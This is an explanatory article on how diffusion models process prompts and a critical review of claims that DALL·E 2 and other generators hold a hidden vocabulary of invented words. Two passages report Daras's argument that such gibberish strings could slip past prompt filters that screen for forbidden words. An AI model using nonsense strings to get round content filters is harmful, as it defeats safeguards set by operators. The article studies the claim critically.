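# Cross-attention maps and sparse autoencoders in text-to-image diffusion models, and what they can show about a hidden vocabulary

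## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a chain of neural networks that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time, and the prompt influences each removal. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen, Stable Diffusion and FLUX all work this way. In 2022 researchers reported that DALL·E 2 repeatedly drew the same sort of thing for certain invented words (strings with no established meaning), and they concluded that the model had a hidden vocabulary. The general claim is that an invented word can consistently stand for a concept inside a model. Testing this claim requires looking at what happens between prompt and picture. Researchers have two main tools for this, both of which use values from particular places in the model. Heat maps show how strongly each part of an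 image drew on a given word, and sparse autoencoders are small networks that break the model's internal values into reusable parts.

Stable Diffusion is a good example because anyone can download it. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three components: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers); a U-Net, which removes the noise; and an autoencoder, which converts images to and from a compressed form. Generating an image from the prompt "a monkey with a hat" uses all three.

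### Tokens and padding

The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the list from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes lower-cased text and a byte pair encoding of about 49,000 entries. Byte pair encoding starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list, and repeats until the list is full. Common words get their own entries. For example, "puppy" is token 6829 in Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a notebook that runs version 1.4 line by line. Rare words are split into pieces that are on the list.

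All five words of the monkey prompt are common enough to be one token each. An invented word normally has no entry in the tokenizer's list, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter fragments that do, and the model receives those. For example, "monkhatter" might become "monk", "hat" and "ter", depending on the list. Each of these fragments has appeared in real captions as part of real words.

The tokenizer then puts a start marker before the prompt and an end marker after it, and adds padding to reach a fixed length. The released code uses 77 positions, while the CLIP paper gives 76. In version 1 the padding is the end marker repeated, so the monkey prompt becomes one start marker, five words and 71 end markers.

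### The text encoder

Each token number selects a vector of 768 numbers from a learned table. The encoder adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence, then passes all 77 sums through a transformer, a network whose layers combine information from different positions. The transformer outputs 77 new vectors of 768 numbers, called embeddings.

In CLIP's text encoder, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If "hat" comes after "monkey" in a prompt, the vector at "hat" can contain information about the monkey, but not the other way round. The start marker has nothing before it, so its vector is the same for every prompt, while the end markers can draw on the whole prompt. When an invented word is split into fragments, only the last fragment and the positions after it can combine information from all of them.

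CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to match each text in a batch to its image, using the vector at the end marker as a summary of the text. Stable Diffusion keeps this encoder fixed and passes all of its vectors to the image network, not just the summary, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Training Stable Diffusion on images therefore changed how the image network responds to the encoder's vectors, but not how the encoder handles an odd string.

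The end markers strongly affect the image. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 pairs of prompts, swapped the end-marker vectors within each pair, and generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images matched the prompt that supplied the end markers better than the prompt that supplied the words. With the words of "a blue bird" and the end markers of "a brown chair", the image showed a chair. Some attributes, especially colour, still came from the words.

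That seems to conflict with *Padding Tone* (2025), which reports that models with a fixed text encoder make almost no use of padding at the encoding stage. *Padding Tone* replaced either the padding or the words with vectors from a prompt made only of padding. For Stable Diffusion 2, replacing the padding barely changed the images (0.02 on KID, a measure of distance between two sets of images), while replacing the words changed them by 31.09. The two findings are probably compatible. In version 1.5 the end marker and the padding are the same token, so Yi and colleagues also exchanged the position that summarises the prompt, whereas *Padding Tone* treats CLIP's end marker as a special case. Either way, an invented word may affect the image through positions other than its own, and measuring only the word's own tokens can miss that effect.

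### The compressed image and the denoising steps

The U-Net works on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the whole process into this compressed space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, because training on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days, much of it used to model detail no viewer would notice. Their autoencoder's encoder shrinks a picture, and its decoder restores it with small losses. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder turns a picture of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours into a latent, a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, which has 48 times fewer numbers.

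To train the image network, the developers take the latent of a captioned picture, add a random amount of noise, and have the network predict the noise from the noisy latent and the caption. In symbols, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise actually added, z_t the noisy latent, t the noise level, c the text embeddings and ε_θ the network's prediction.

Generation reverses this process. The program fills the 64 × 64 grid with pure noise, uses the network to predict that noise, subtracts part of the prediction, and repeats. Each pass is called a denoising step, and Stable Diffusion typically uses 30 to 50. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. A number called the seed fixes the initial noise, so "a monkey with a hat" gives a different picture for each seed. Features that the pictures share across seeds can be attributed to the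 prompt and the model's general tendencies.

Yi and colleagues found that an image's overall shape settles early and its texture comes later, and that the prompt has most of its effect in the early phase. When they dropped the prompt for the last 30 of 50 steps in version 1.5, the images stayed close to the originals, scoring 0.971 on a similarity measure where identical images score 1. The score fell to 0.838 when they dropped the prompt for the last 40 steps, and to 0.539 when they dropped it throughout. The early steps are therefore the place to look for a word's effect on what the picture depicts.

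### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained as above follows prompts only loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition (here, the caption) at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. CompVis did this for 10 per cent of the training examples in versions 1-3 and 1-4. At generation time the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program exaggerates the difference:

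guided prediction = ε_empty + s · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Here ε_prompt is the prediction for "a monkey with a hat", ε_empty is the prediction for an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. With s = 1, the empty prediction cancels out and the prompt's effect is not exaggerated. The Calvin University notebook uses s = 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) · ε_prompt − w · ε_empty, so their w is s − 1.) Guidance makes samples look better but reduces their variety. DALL·E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

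Guidance complicates any argument based on repeated images. If an invented word shifts the noise prediction slightly towards birds, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies that shift by 7.5 at every step, and ten seeds may well produce ten birds. The agreement would be real, but it would be a poor guide to how strong the association was before guidance amplified it.

### Attention

The text embeddings enter the U-Net through cross-attention, the operation by which each image position takes in information from the prompt's tokens. Rombach and colleagues use the standard formula:

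Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

- Q holds the queries, one row for each image position. The network gets each row by multiplying the activation at that position (the vector of numbers a layer produces there) by a learned matrix W_Q.
- K holds the keys, one row for each token, from the text embeddings and a second learned matrix W_K.
- V holds the values, also one row for each token, from the same text embeddings and a third matrix W_V.
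- d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of image position and token, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length.
- Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In cross-attention, the queries come from the image and the keys and values from the text. At a layer where the picture in progress has 16 × 16 positions, the weights form a table of 256 rows and 77 columns. If the query at a position where the monkey's face is forming matches the key for "monkey" well, the "monkey" column has a high weight in that row, and the position receives a large share of the "monkey" value vector. Rearranging one column into a 16 × 16 grid gives the data for a heat map. The weights show how much of a token's value vector each position received,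 but not what that vector contains.

Averaging over prompts in version 1.5, Yi and colleagues found that more than 0.9 of the attention weight goes to the start marker, which contains no information about the prompt. The five words and the 71 end markers share the rest. Yi and colleagues suggest that the start marker adjusts the weights on everything else.

A U-Net has many cross-attention layers, and each layer runs several copies of the operation side by side (its heads), with separate matrices.

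### The residual stream

The result of an attention layer doesn't replace the activation at an image position. The network adds it. For the blocks that contain cross-attention, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write this as

D_out = D_in + T(D_in, c)

where D_in is the running vector at each position before the block, T the block's computation, c the text embeddings and D_out the vector afterwards. The running vector is the residual stream. Each block reads it and adds an update. In the blocks Surkov and colleagues examined, the stream has 16 × 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each.

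Because of this additive structure, researchers can record either the stream itself or one block's contribution to it (D_out − D_in). They can also intervene simply by adding a vector of their own at some positions, which the later blocks will process along with everything else.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

A U-Net shrinks the picture in progress through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), convolutions handle local detail, self-attention among image positions supplies the global context, and cross-attention brings in the text. In SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, eleven blocks contain cross-attention. Image positions draw on the text embeddings but don't change them, so the vector at "monkey" stays exactly as the text encoder produced it in every block and at every step.

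Diffusion transformers drop the shrinking and enlarging and treat patches of the latent as a sequence of tokens, much like words. Some early ones kept cross-attention. Most of the leading models now use a design from Stable Diffusion 3, according to *TIDE* (2026). The paper behind that model, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), calls the design MM-DiT, for multimodal diffusion transformer, and FLUX uses it too. It puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence, and both supply queries, keys and values. The attention formula is unchanged except that, as *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) sets out, K and V now stack the text rows on top of the image rows:

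K = [K_text; K_image], V = [V_text; V_image]

*Seg4Diff* (2025) divides the resulting table of weights into four regions: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. Only the image-to-text region corresponds to what a U-Net's cross-attention computes, but here each image token's weights on text and image tokens together add up to 1. FLUX has two kinds of block, one with separate matrices for text and image and one that uses the same matrices for both.

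Because text tokens take in information from the image, their vectors change from block to block. *Padding Tone* shows that FLUX's padding tokens carry almost no information when they leave the text encoder, but that the model stores information in them during denoising, and many develop strong attention links with the main objects in the image. Midway through FLUX, the vector at "monkey" may likewise hold information from the developing image as well as from the word, which makes it harder to tell what the word itself contributed.

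### The models, and who can look inside them

Five models recur in the research. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the CLIP encoder described above. Stable Diffusion 2 has a U-Net of 865 million parameters and a different text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, according to Stability AI, which released it. SDXL is also a U-Net model. SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL, meaning its developers trained it to do in one to four denoising steps what SDXL does in twenty or more. By default it uses no classifier-free guidance. It appeals to researchers in large part because one pass through one network is far easier to analyse than dozens of guided passes. FLUX is the only diffusion transformer of the five. It comes in several variants, including the fast FLUX-schnell, which Surkov and colleagues ran in one and four steps.

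In a black-box study of any such model, researchers have access only to prompts and images. They can try thousands of strings, vary the seed and count what appears. In a white-box study, they can also read or change internal values such as embeddings, attention weights and the residual stream. These values exist only while the network runs, and a web service returns only the finished picture, so researchers need the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up matrices such as W_Q and W_K, to run the network themselves. Yi and colleagues could not have exchanged end markers between two prompts without this access.

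OpenAI and Google withheld the weights of DALL·E 2 and Imagen, citing ethical concerns. Tang and colleagues describe this as an obstacle that the open release of Stable Diffusion removed. Outside researchers therefore can't examine the internals of DALL·E 2, the model that gave rise to the vocabulary claim. They can look for invented words inside Stable Diffusion or FLUX, but those models were trained separately, and a string that reliably produces birds in DALL·E 2 may not do so in them.

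## What prompting alone has shown about invented words

The hidden vocabulary claim comes from *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), by Giannis Daras, a doctoral student, and Alexandros Dimakis, both at the University of Texas at Austin. They ran a black-box study of DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's API, and the critics who responded had no more access to the model than they did.

### How Daras and Dimakis found their strings

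DALL·E 2 was bad at drawing text. When a prompt called for writing in the picture, the model usually drew letters that spelled nothing. Daras and Dimakis used these letters as a source of invented words, in three steps:

1. Ask for a picture that contains text on some subject, for example "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles."
2. Read the letters in the picture and type them out.
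3. Use the typed string as a new prompt and see what the model draws.

The farmers picture contained "Vicootes", which produced images of vegetables when used as a prompt, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds. Running the farmers prompt again yielded "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs or pests. A prompt about two whales discussing food gave a caption transcribed as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", which produced seafood.

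They then used the strings as nouns. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced birds eating bugs in some of the images. When they asked for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" in different styles, the model sometimes drew flying insects instead of birds, but it consistently drew something that could fly.

Daras and Dimakis report that about half of the images for the "Contarra" string showed bugs or pests, and the rest showed other things, mostly animals. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was much more robust. Some of the text that DALL·E 2 drew gave random pictures when they fed it back, and they write that finding robust strings takes a lot of experimentation. They don't say how many strings they tried, which matters because anyone who tries enough random strings will find a few that look meaningful. They argue that even a few such strings are a security problem,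 since a user could use them to get past a filter that screens prompts for forbidden words.

### The five parts of the claim

To say that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" means birds is to say several things at once, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another. The claim has five parts:

- **Repeatability.** The string gives the same kind of thing from one random seed to the next.
- **Stability.** It still does so when the rest of the prompt changes.
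- **Combination.** It works together with other words as an ordinary noun would.
- **Link to drawn text.** The strings that the model draws in a picture are related in meaning to the prompt for that picture.
- **Shared representation.** Inside the model, the string and the ordinary word "bird" lead to the same internal values, or nearly the same.

An invented word could produce the same kind of image every time and still have no connection to the text that appears in generated images. It could also work consistently as a prompt by itself but fail in a sentence. More prompting could settle every part of the hidden-vocabulary claim except whether there is a shared representation.

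### Repeatability

The evidence is good for one string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, argued in a Twitter thread that DALL·E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. But he conceded at the end that this string gives birds every time, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Daras reported in reply to the critics that "Apoploe" gave birds in 10 images out of 10. That is a small sample, and a string that gave birds only 74 per cent of the time would still score ten out of ten about once in twenty attempts. But the result is hard to attribute to luck unless the model draws birds for a great many strings.

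The reply also compared the string with real names, because several people had noticed that it looks like zoological Latin. The Conversation pointed out in June 2022 that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the family of swifts. Hilton's best guess was random chance, but Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* also quotes Hilton's suggestion that the string looks like the two-part Latin name of a bird or bug. Daras found that "Apodidae" produced birds in only about 1 in 10 images, while "Apodidae Ploceidae" (swifts and weaverbirds) produced them in 10 out of 10.

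The invented word did better than "Apodidae", the real name of a bird family, so a resemblance to that name can't be the whole explanation. A resemblance to the pair "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae" might be. "Apoploe" begins with the first three letters of one name and continues with the first three of the other, and the text encoder receives words as fragments, so it may blend what it has learned about both. "Ploceidae" alone may also account for the pair's result. A count from ten more images, prompted with only that name, would help to decide.

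Any string should produce somewhat repeatable images, because the text encoder gives it the same vectors every time and guidance amplifies their effect. About a day into the dispute, the AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) argued similarly that the "secret words" are just random strings, and that a random string can map to a consistent region of the embedding space, where the model places related concepts near one another. If so, a string could repeatedly produce birds even if the model had developed no vocabulary.

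A meaningless prompt can also give the same picture repeatedly because it triggers a default image, and this consistency is easy to mistake for meaning. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) describes default images as near-identical pictures that a model produces for many unrelated prompts, typically when it doesn't recognise the words. The researchers used Midjourney, a commercial image generator that outsiders can only prompt. They wrote 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to recognise, including made-up names, corrupted words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, and words from Finnish and Tagalog, and generated four images for each with a single fixed seed. They sorted the 520 images by eye and found ten recurring pictures. One of these, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird where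 a hat would be, and it came up for prompts that had nothing in common.

They then looked for the same pattern in 757,728 images that users had made from 189,432 short prompts. A program grouped images that looked alike, then threw out every group whose prompts shared a word too often or were too close in meaning. Some groups remained, so default images also occur in ordinary use.

A tester who typed only "tractoajrte" into Midjourney and saw the same woman in every picture could check whether the word means that woman by typing other nonsense words. If she appears again, she may be a default picture. Daras and Dimakis's strings produced vegetables, birds, bugs and seafood, which one default picture can't explain. Several defaults might, and birds were among the main motifs in Midjourney's defaults. Their paper doesn't give a base rate, meaning the share of random strings of similar length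 for which DALL·E 2 draws birds.

"Crungus" needs the same check. In June 2022 the voice actor and streamer Guy Kelly typed this made-up word into DALL·E Mini, a small free model unrelated to DALL·E 2 despite its name, and got a series of demonic creatures, as TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon* reported. The pictures consistently showed a hairy, monstrous humanoid. People proposed various sources, including the Alpine demon Krampus, but the prompt "Krampus" gave different pictures. That comparison is useful, but it rules out only one explanation. For a long time nobody had tested "Crungus" against a large set of other invented words.

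### Fraser's test of 354 strings

Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran such a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser proposes that "Crungus" works because of how it sounds. A phonestheme is a cluster of sounds that recurs in words of related meaning, such as gl- in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". "Crungus" has the cr- of "crash" and "crush", the -ung- of "fungus" and "dungeon", and the Latin ending -us. If the text encoder has learned these associations, new words built from such clusters should produce more consistent pictures than random strings.

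Fraser built 200 strings by joining one of ten openings (such as cr-, gl- and sn-), one of ten middles (such as -ung-, -oom- and -ash-) and one of eight endings (such as -oid, -ax and -ix). For comparison, Fraser added 100 random pronounceable strings, 50 unpronounceable ones and four words with known associations. The model made 16 images of each string from the prompt "a …", using the same 16 seeds every time, for a total of 5,664 images.

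The score, Purity@1, is the share of a string's 16 images whose nearest neighbour among the other 5,663 images came from the same string. The nearest neighbour is the image with the most similar vector from a CLIP image encoder. If 12 of the "crashax" images have another "crashax" image as their nearest neighbour, "crashax" scores 0.75.

| Group | Examples | Strings | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Strings scoring 1.0 |
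|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | snudgeoid, crashax | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
| Random, pronounceable | diwoz, ramum | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Random, unpronounceable | nkblq, rjrv | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known associations | crungus, goblin, fungus, mushroom | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 |

This is a better test of repeatability than a row of pictures on Twitter, because it has controls and guards against default images. If fifty strings all produced the same default image, their images would be one another's neighbours and all fifty strings would score low. The scores also show that repeatability proves little. If neighbours were random, a string would score about 0.003 (15 out of 5,663). The unpronounceable strings averaged roughly fifty times that, although their median was zero and more than half of them probably mean nothing.

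The measure has two weaknesses. Sixteen images that form eight look-alike pairs, each pair showing something different, would score 1.0, so that score doesn't guarantee the single tight cluster Fraser describes. A word with a clear meaning can also score low if other strings produce similar pictures. Of the four known words, only "mushroom" reached 1.0. "Crungus", "goblin" and "fungus" averaged about 0.56, perhaps because several of the invented words also produced goblin-like creatures. "Crungus", the word that prompted the study, fell short of the threshold in this test, although Fraser describes it as consistent across seeds, models and platforms.

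Fraser's main conclusion is that the sound clusters explain the gap between 0.371 and 0.209. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001, with a medium effect size), although the test treats the 200 strings as independent when they all share the same 28 parts. The cause is much less clear. Fraser says the sound clusters are the only systematic difference between the two groups, but the groups also differ in length. The built strings have five to nine letters, while the patterns for the random ones allow only three to five.

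A more serious difficulty is that Fraser found existing meanings for four of the seven strings that scored 1.0, and dropped them. "Drudgea" matched the Drudge Report, a news site. "Skogum" contains "skog", which is Swedish for forest, and its images showed forests. "Crashor" and "groomus" contain the complete English words "crash" and "groom". Fraser kept "snudgeoid" (robots), "crashax" (dune buggies) and "broomix" (characters in the style of French and Belgian comics) as new concepts built from sound alone.

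After Fraser's exclusions, 3 of the 200 built strings have a perfect score and no known source: "crashax", "broomix" and "snudgeoid". But Fraser excluded "crashor" and "groomus" for containing real words, and the same rule should exclude "crashax", which contains "crash", and "broomix", which contains "broom". Fraser lists "broom", with its associations of witches and cleaning, as one of the parts of "broomix". Applying the rule evenly leaves only "snudgeoid", or 1 in 200, and the model drew robots for that string, which shares its ending with "android" and "humanoid". Among the unpronounceable strings the rate is 1 in 50, because "wtxmtb" also scored 1.0. Fraser attributes that score to a quirk of the tokenizer, which may be right, but such a quirk could also explain "snudgeoid".

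The problem probably extends to the whole group of 200. Fraser's dictionary check removed strings that were English words but kept strings that merely contained one. Of the hundred ways to join Fraser's openings and middles, more than twenty spell an everyday word, including "gloom", "sludge", "skunk", "thrash" and "sloth". The higher average may therefore come from sound associations, from whole words inside the strings, or from both. Scoring the strings without such words separately would help distinguish these explanations. The results for the endings don't support the sound theory either. Fraser calls -ix arguably the strongest phonestheme of all, citing "broomix" and its likeness to "Asterix", yet strings ending in -ix had the lowest average of the eight endings, at 0.295.

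All of this depends on how the tokenizer splits the strings, and Fraser only guesses at the split, writing that the tokenizer "likely" breaks "snudgeoid" into pieces with mechanical and humanoid associations. CLIP's tokenizer is public, and running it would show the actual pieces in seconds. Even without it, prompts such as "a crash" and "a broom" would have been informative controls. If "a crash" also produces dune buggies, sound symbolism isn't needed to explain "crashax".

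### Stability when the prompt changes

Hilton's main objection was that the strings stop working when other words are added to the prompt. HotHardware reports that adding "3D render" to the prompt with the "Contarra" string produced sea-related things instead of bugs, and Vice describes the results as undersea creatures and rocks. Adding "cartoons" to the same string produced pictures of grandmothers, which the word "bug" would be unlikely to do.

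Daras replied that the vocabulary seems robust in easy prompts and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. The generator may have low confidence when given these strings, so that a small change to the prompt pushes it in a random direction. Daras wrote that "Vicootes" means vegetables in some contexts and not in others. This fits Simonen and colleagues' account of Midjourney, in which familiar words overshadow unfamiliar ones in the same prompt. But the reply concedes much of the vocabulary claim, because a word that means vegetables only when nothing else competes with it is closer to a weak tendency than to an entry in a vocabulary.

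Daras also called the strings an adversarial attack, meaning an input chosen to make a system misbehave, and pointed out that an attack needn't succeed every time. A system that behaves unpredictably even one time in ten has a security problem. But occasional success doesn't show that a string has a meaning, because for that it would have to behave roughly as a word does.

Prompting could measure how steady an ordinary word is under the same treatment. One could put "Apoploe vesrreaitais", "bird" and a few random strings into the same contexts, such as "a 3D render of …" and "a cartoon of …", generate the same number of images for each, and have someone who doesn't know the prompts count the birds. Hilton mostly tested the "Contarra" string, which produced bugs only half the time to begin with. The paper's own style test suggests that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would be steadier, though with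 some insects among the birds.

### Combination with other words

"Birds eating bugs" is the paper's most striking result and the one that most needs a control. If the first string produces birds, the prompt already amounts to "birds eating" something, and bugs are a likely food. The second string might have contributed nothing. To find out, Daras and Dimakis would have needed to replace it with other nonsense, or leave it out, and count the bugs again. They could also have reversed the order of the strings and looked for bugs eating birds. The Conversation reported that individual gibberish words don't necessarily combine into a coherent picture.

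Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) illustrate such controls with ordinary words in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*. They tested whether DALL·E 2 gives each word in a prompt a single role, as a human reader does. Their prompt "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all 12 images. To check that the model doesn't produce golden fish by default, they also tried "A fish and an ingot", which gave none. Across six such pairs of prompts, the property that belonged to one object also appeared on the other in 97.2 per cent of images, compared with 15.2 per cent for the controls. In ten further pairs, the name of one object altered another object. For example, "A zebra and a street" tended to give a street with a zebra crossing. The unwanted property appeared in 92.5 per cent of those images and in 6.6 per cent of the controls.

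Rassin and colleagues also tested 17 prompts containing a word with two senses, generating 12 images for each. The model drew both senses in 80.3 per cent of the images. For example, 11 of the 12 images for "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" showed both the animal and a baseball bat. Only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without any context. For most of the other words, the model tended to draw one sense, and the researchers got the second to appear by adding words that suited it.

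DALL·E 2 used real words more loosely than people do, so invented words can reasonably be held to a lower standard. If "bass" by itself gives both a fish and a guitar, a string shouldn't be ruled out just because it gives both bugs and other animals. However, added context in these tests usually brought in a second sense alongside the first, whereas in Hilton's tests the bugs disappeared.

Leakage also makes it hard to tell which part of a prompt produced which part of a picture. When Rassin and colleagues asked for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", which describes a crane without using the word, the model drew a construction crane as well as the bird. A bug in a picture of birds eating could arise in a similar way. The effects also differ between models. In the group's preliminary tests, DALL·E Mini drew only the common meaning of each ambiguous word. Stable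 Diffusion seemed to mix meanings less often than DALL·E 2, partly because it often failed to follow the prompt at all.

### The link to the text in the picture

The claim that DALL·E 2's drawn text carries meaning is the weakest of the five parts. *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* (Felton, 2022) reports that Hilton repeated the whales prompt until a picture contained legible letters, which read "Evve waeles". Hilton thought this was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and that Daras had been lucky with the string that produced images of seafood.

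According to Bach, the model assembles letters and parts of letters much as it does the rest of a picture, but too coarsely to spell. The result partly resembles the word the prompt asks for and differs every time. A misspelt "whales" may well produce whales when used as a prompt, because enough of the word survives. English spelling can explain that link between the drawn text and the original prompt without a hidden vocabulary. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has no such resemblance to "vegetables".

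The prompt was about farmers discussing vegetables, but the string in the resulting image produced pictures of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers may be talking about birds that interfere with their crop. A similar explanation would have been available for insects, rain or tractors. When the tester decides what counts as a match after seeing the picture, nearly everything on a farm will match. The tester also has some choice in how to transcribe the string. The paper gives the whales string as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea." and adds that this is only close to what the picture shows, while the version that circulated on Twitter was "Wa ch zod rea".

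A proper test would be tedious but not difficult. A tester would generate a few hundred pictures with captions drawn in them, covering, say, twenty subjects, then transcribe every caption and feed each one back as a prompt. People who haven't seen the original prompts would then choose which of the twenty subjects best fits each new picture. If the drawn text carries meaning, they should choose the original subject clearly more often than one time in twenty, even with plain misspellings removed from the set of captions.

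### Shared representation, and the end of access to DALL·E 2

Daras and Dimakis conjecture that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, so that the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lies close to the vector for "bird". Pictures can't confirm this, because other processes inside the model would also produce ten birds out of ten. The encoder might place the string far from "bird", in a region that ordinary captions never reach, from which the image network happens to produce birds. Or the string's fragments might contribute separate features, such as feathers from one and Latin labels from another, that combine into a bird only during the denoising steps.

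If the string could replace "bird" in a thousand prompts with no visible change, that would be strong evidence that the two have interchangeable effects on the pictures, and it would make a shared representation more plausible. It still wouldn't show whether they come together in the text encoder or at some later stage. Rassin and colleagues couldn't settle a similar question about ordinary words. From the crane that appeared without being named in the prompt, they suggest that the model first maps things into a space of concepts and then draws them, but they leave open whether the fault lies in the text encoding or in the generator. A white-box study could compare the vectors for the invented word and the ordinary word directly.

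OpenAI never released the weights that such a study of DALL·E 2 would need, and now the prompting tests can't be run either. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gave developers notice on 14 November 2025 and removed DALL·E 2 from its API on 12 May 2026, together with DALL·E 3. The missing count for "Ploceidae", the base rate of birds for random strings and the control for "birds eating bugs" would each have taken an afternoon while the model was available.

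## What the text encoder does to an invented word

The main alternative to a hidden vocabulary is that an invented word gets its meaning from its parts. The tokenizer splits the word into pieces, each piece carries associations from the real words it occurs in, and the text encoder blends these associations before the image network runs. On this account, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces images of birds because its pieces are associated with birds, and the model doesn't need to have learned a meaning for the whole string. Outsiders can test much of this because DALL·E 2 used a CLIP text encoder and OpenAI released CLIP.

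### From spelling to pieces

*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that "apoploe" may divide into "apo", "plo" and "e". Under this illustrative split, the vector at "e" would be the first that could combine all three pieces. The end markers could draw on those pieces and on the pieces of "vesrreaitais".

The article reports a Twitter user's theory that "apo" and "plo" may be common in the Latin names of birds, so that using both gives birds. The theory also applies to the less reliable string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". If its pieces occur with bugs half the time and with other animals the rest of the time, the images should divide in the same way. Latin names may well have been in the training data, since The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* says the data included many non-English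 words. Byte pair encoding also supports the theory. A common word such as "apology" probably has its own entry, so the fragment "apo" gets its associations from rarer words that the tokenizer has to split, including scientific names. But the theory came without any count of these pieces in bird names, so it remains a guess.

There is better evidence that spelling alone can shift an embedding. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested CLIP and Stable Diffusion for a well-known psychological effect, in which most people shown a spiky shape and a round one call the spiky one "kiki" and the round one "bouba". They built 648 invented words, half (such as "kitaki") from letters associated with sharpness and half (such as "bodubo") from letters associated with roundness. They computed the direction in CLIP's embedding space that separates ten adjectives like "spiky" from ten like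 "plump", and scored each invented word by its position along that direction. For CLIP they scored the text embedding of a prompt containing the word, and for Stable Diffusion they scored the generated images. They report strong evidence of the effect in both models.

This gives some support to Fraser's theory of sound clusters. All 648 words have six letters, so length can't explain the result, although it might explain the result of Fraser's test. But roundness is a much broader property than "bird". The test also treats each model as a whole, so it can't show whether the effect comes from the tokenizer's pieces or from later layers.

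### Vectors between two words

The blending account also requires the image network to draw something recognisable from a vector that belongs to no real word. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They drew 1,000 random pairs from a list of common, easily pictured nouns, encoded "a photo of a …" for each noun, and mixed the two sets of vectors:

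e = r · e_A + (1 − r) · e_B

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings for the two nouns, and r is the first noun's share of the mixture, from 0.1 to 0.9. The diffusion model generated ten images from each mixture, and a program used CLIP to check each image for each noun. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which at least two of the ten images passed.

| Share of first noun (r) | First noun appears | Second noun appears | Both in the same image |
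|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 100% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 27% | 26% |
| All nine ratios | 73% | 74% | 39% |

Some blends put two things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave. Others merge them, such as an armoured spider from "armour" and "spider". The 62 per cent is a share of pairs, not images, so a pair counts as blended even if eight of its ten images show only one noun. Matsuhira and colleagues acknowledge that the program makes mistakes on abstract images.

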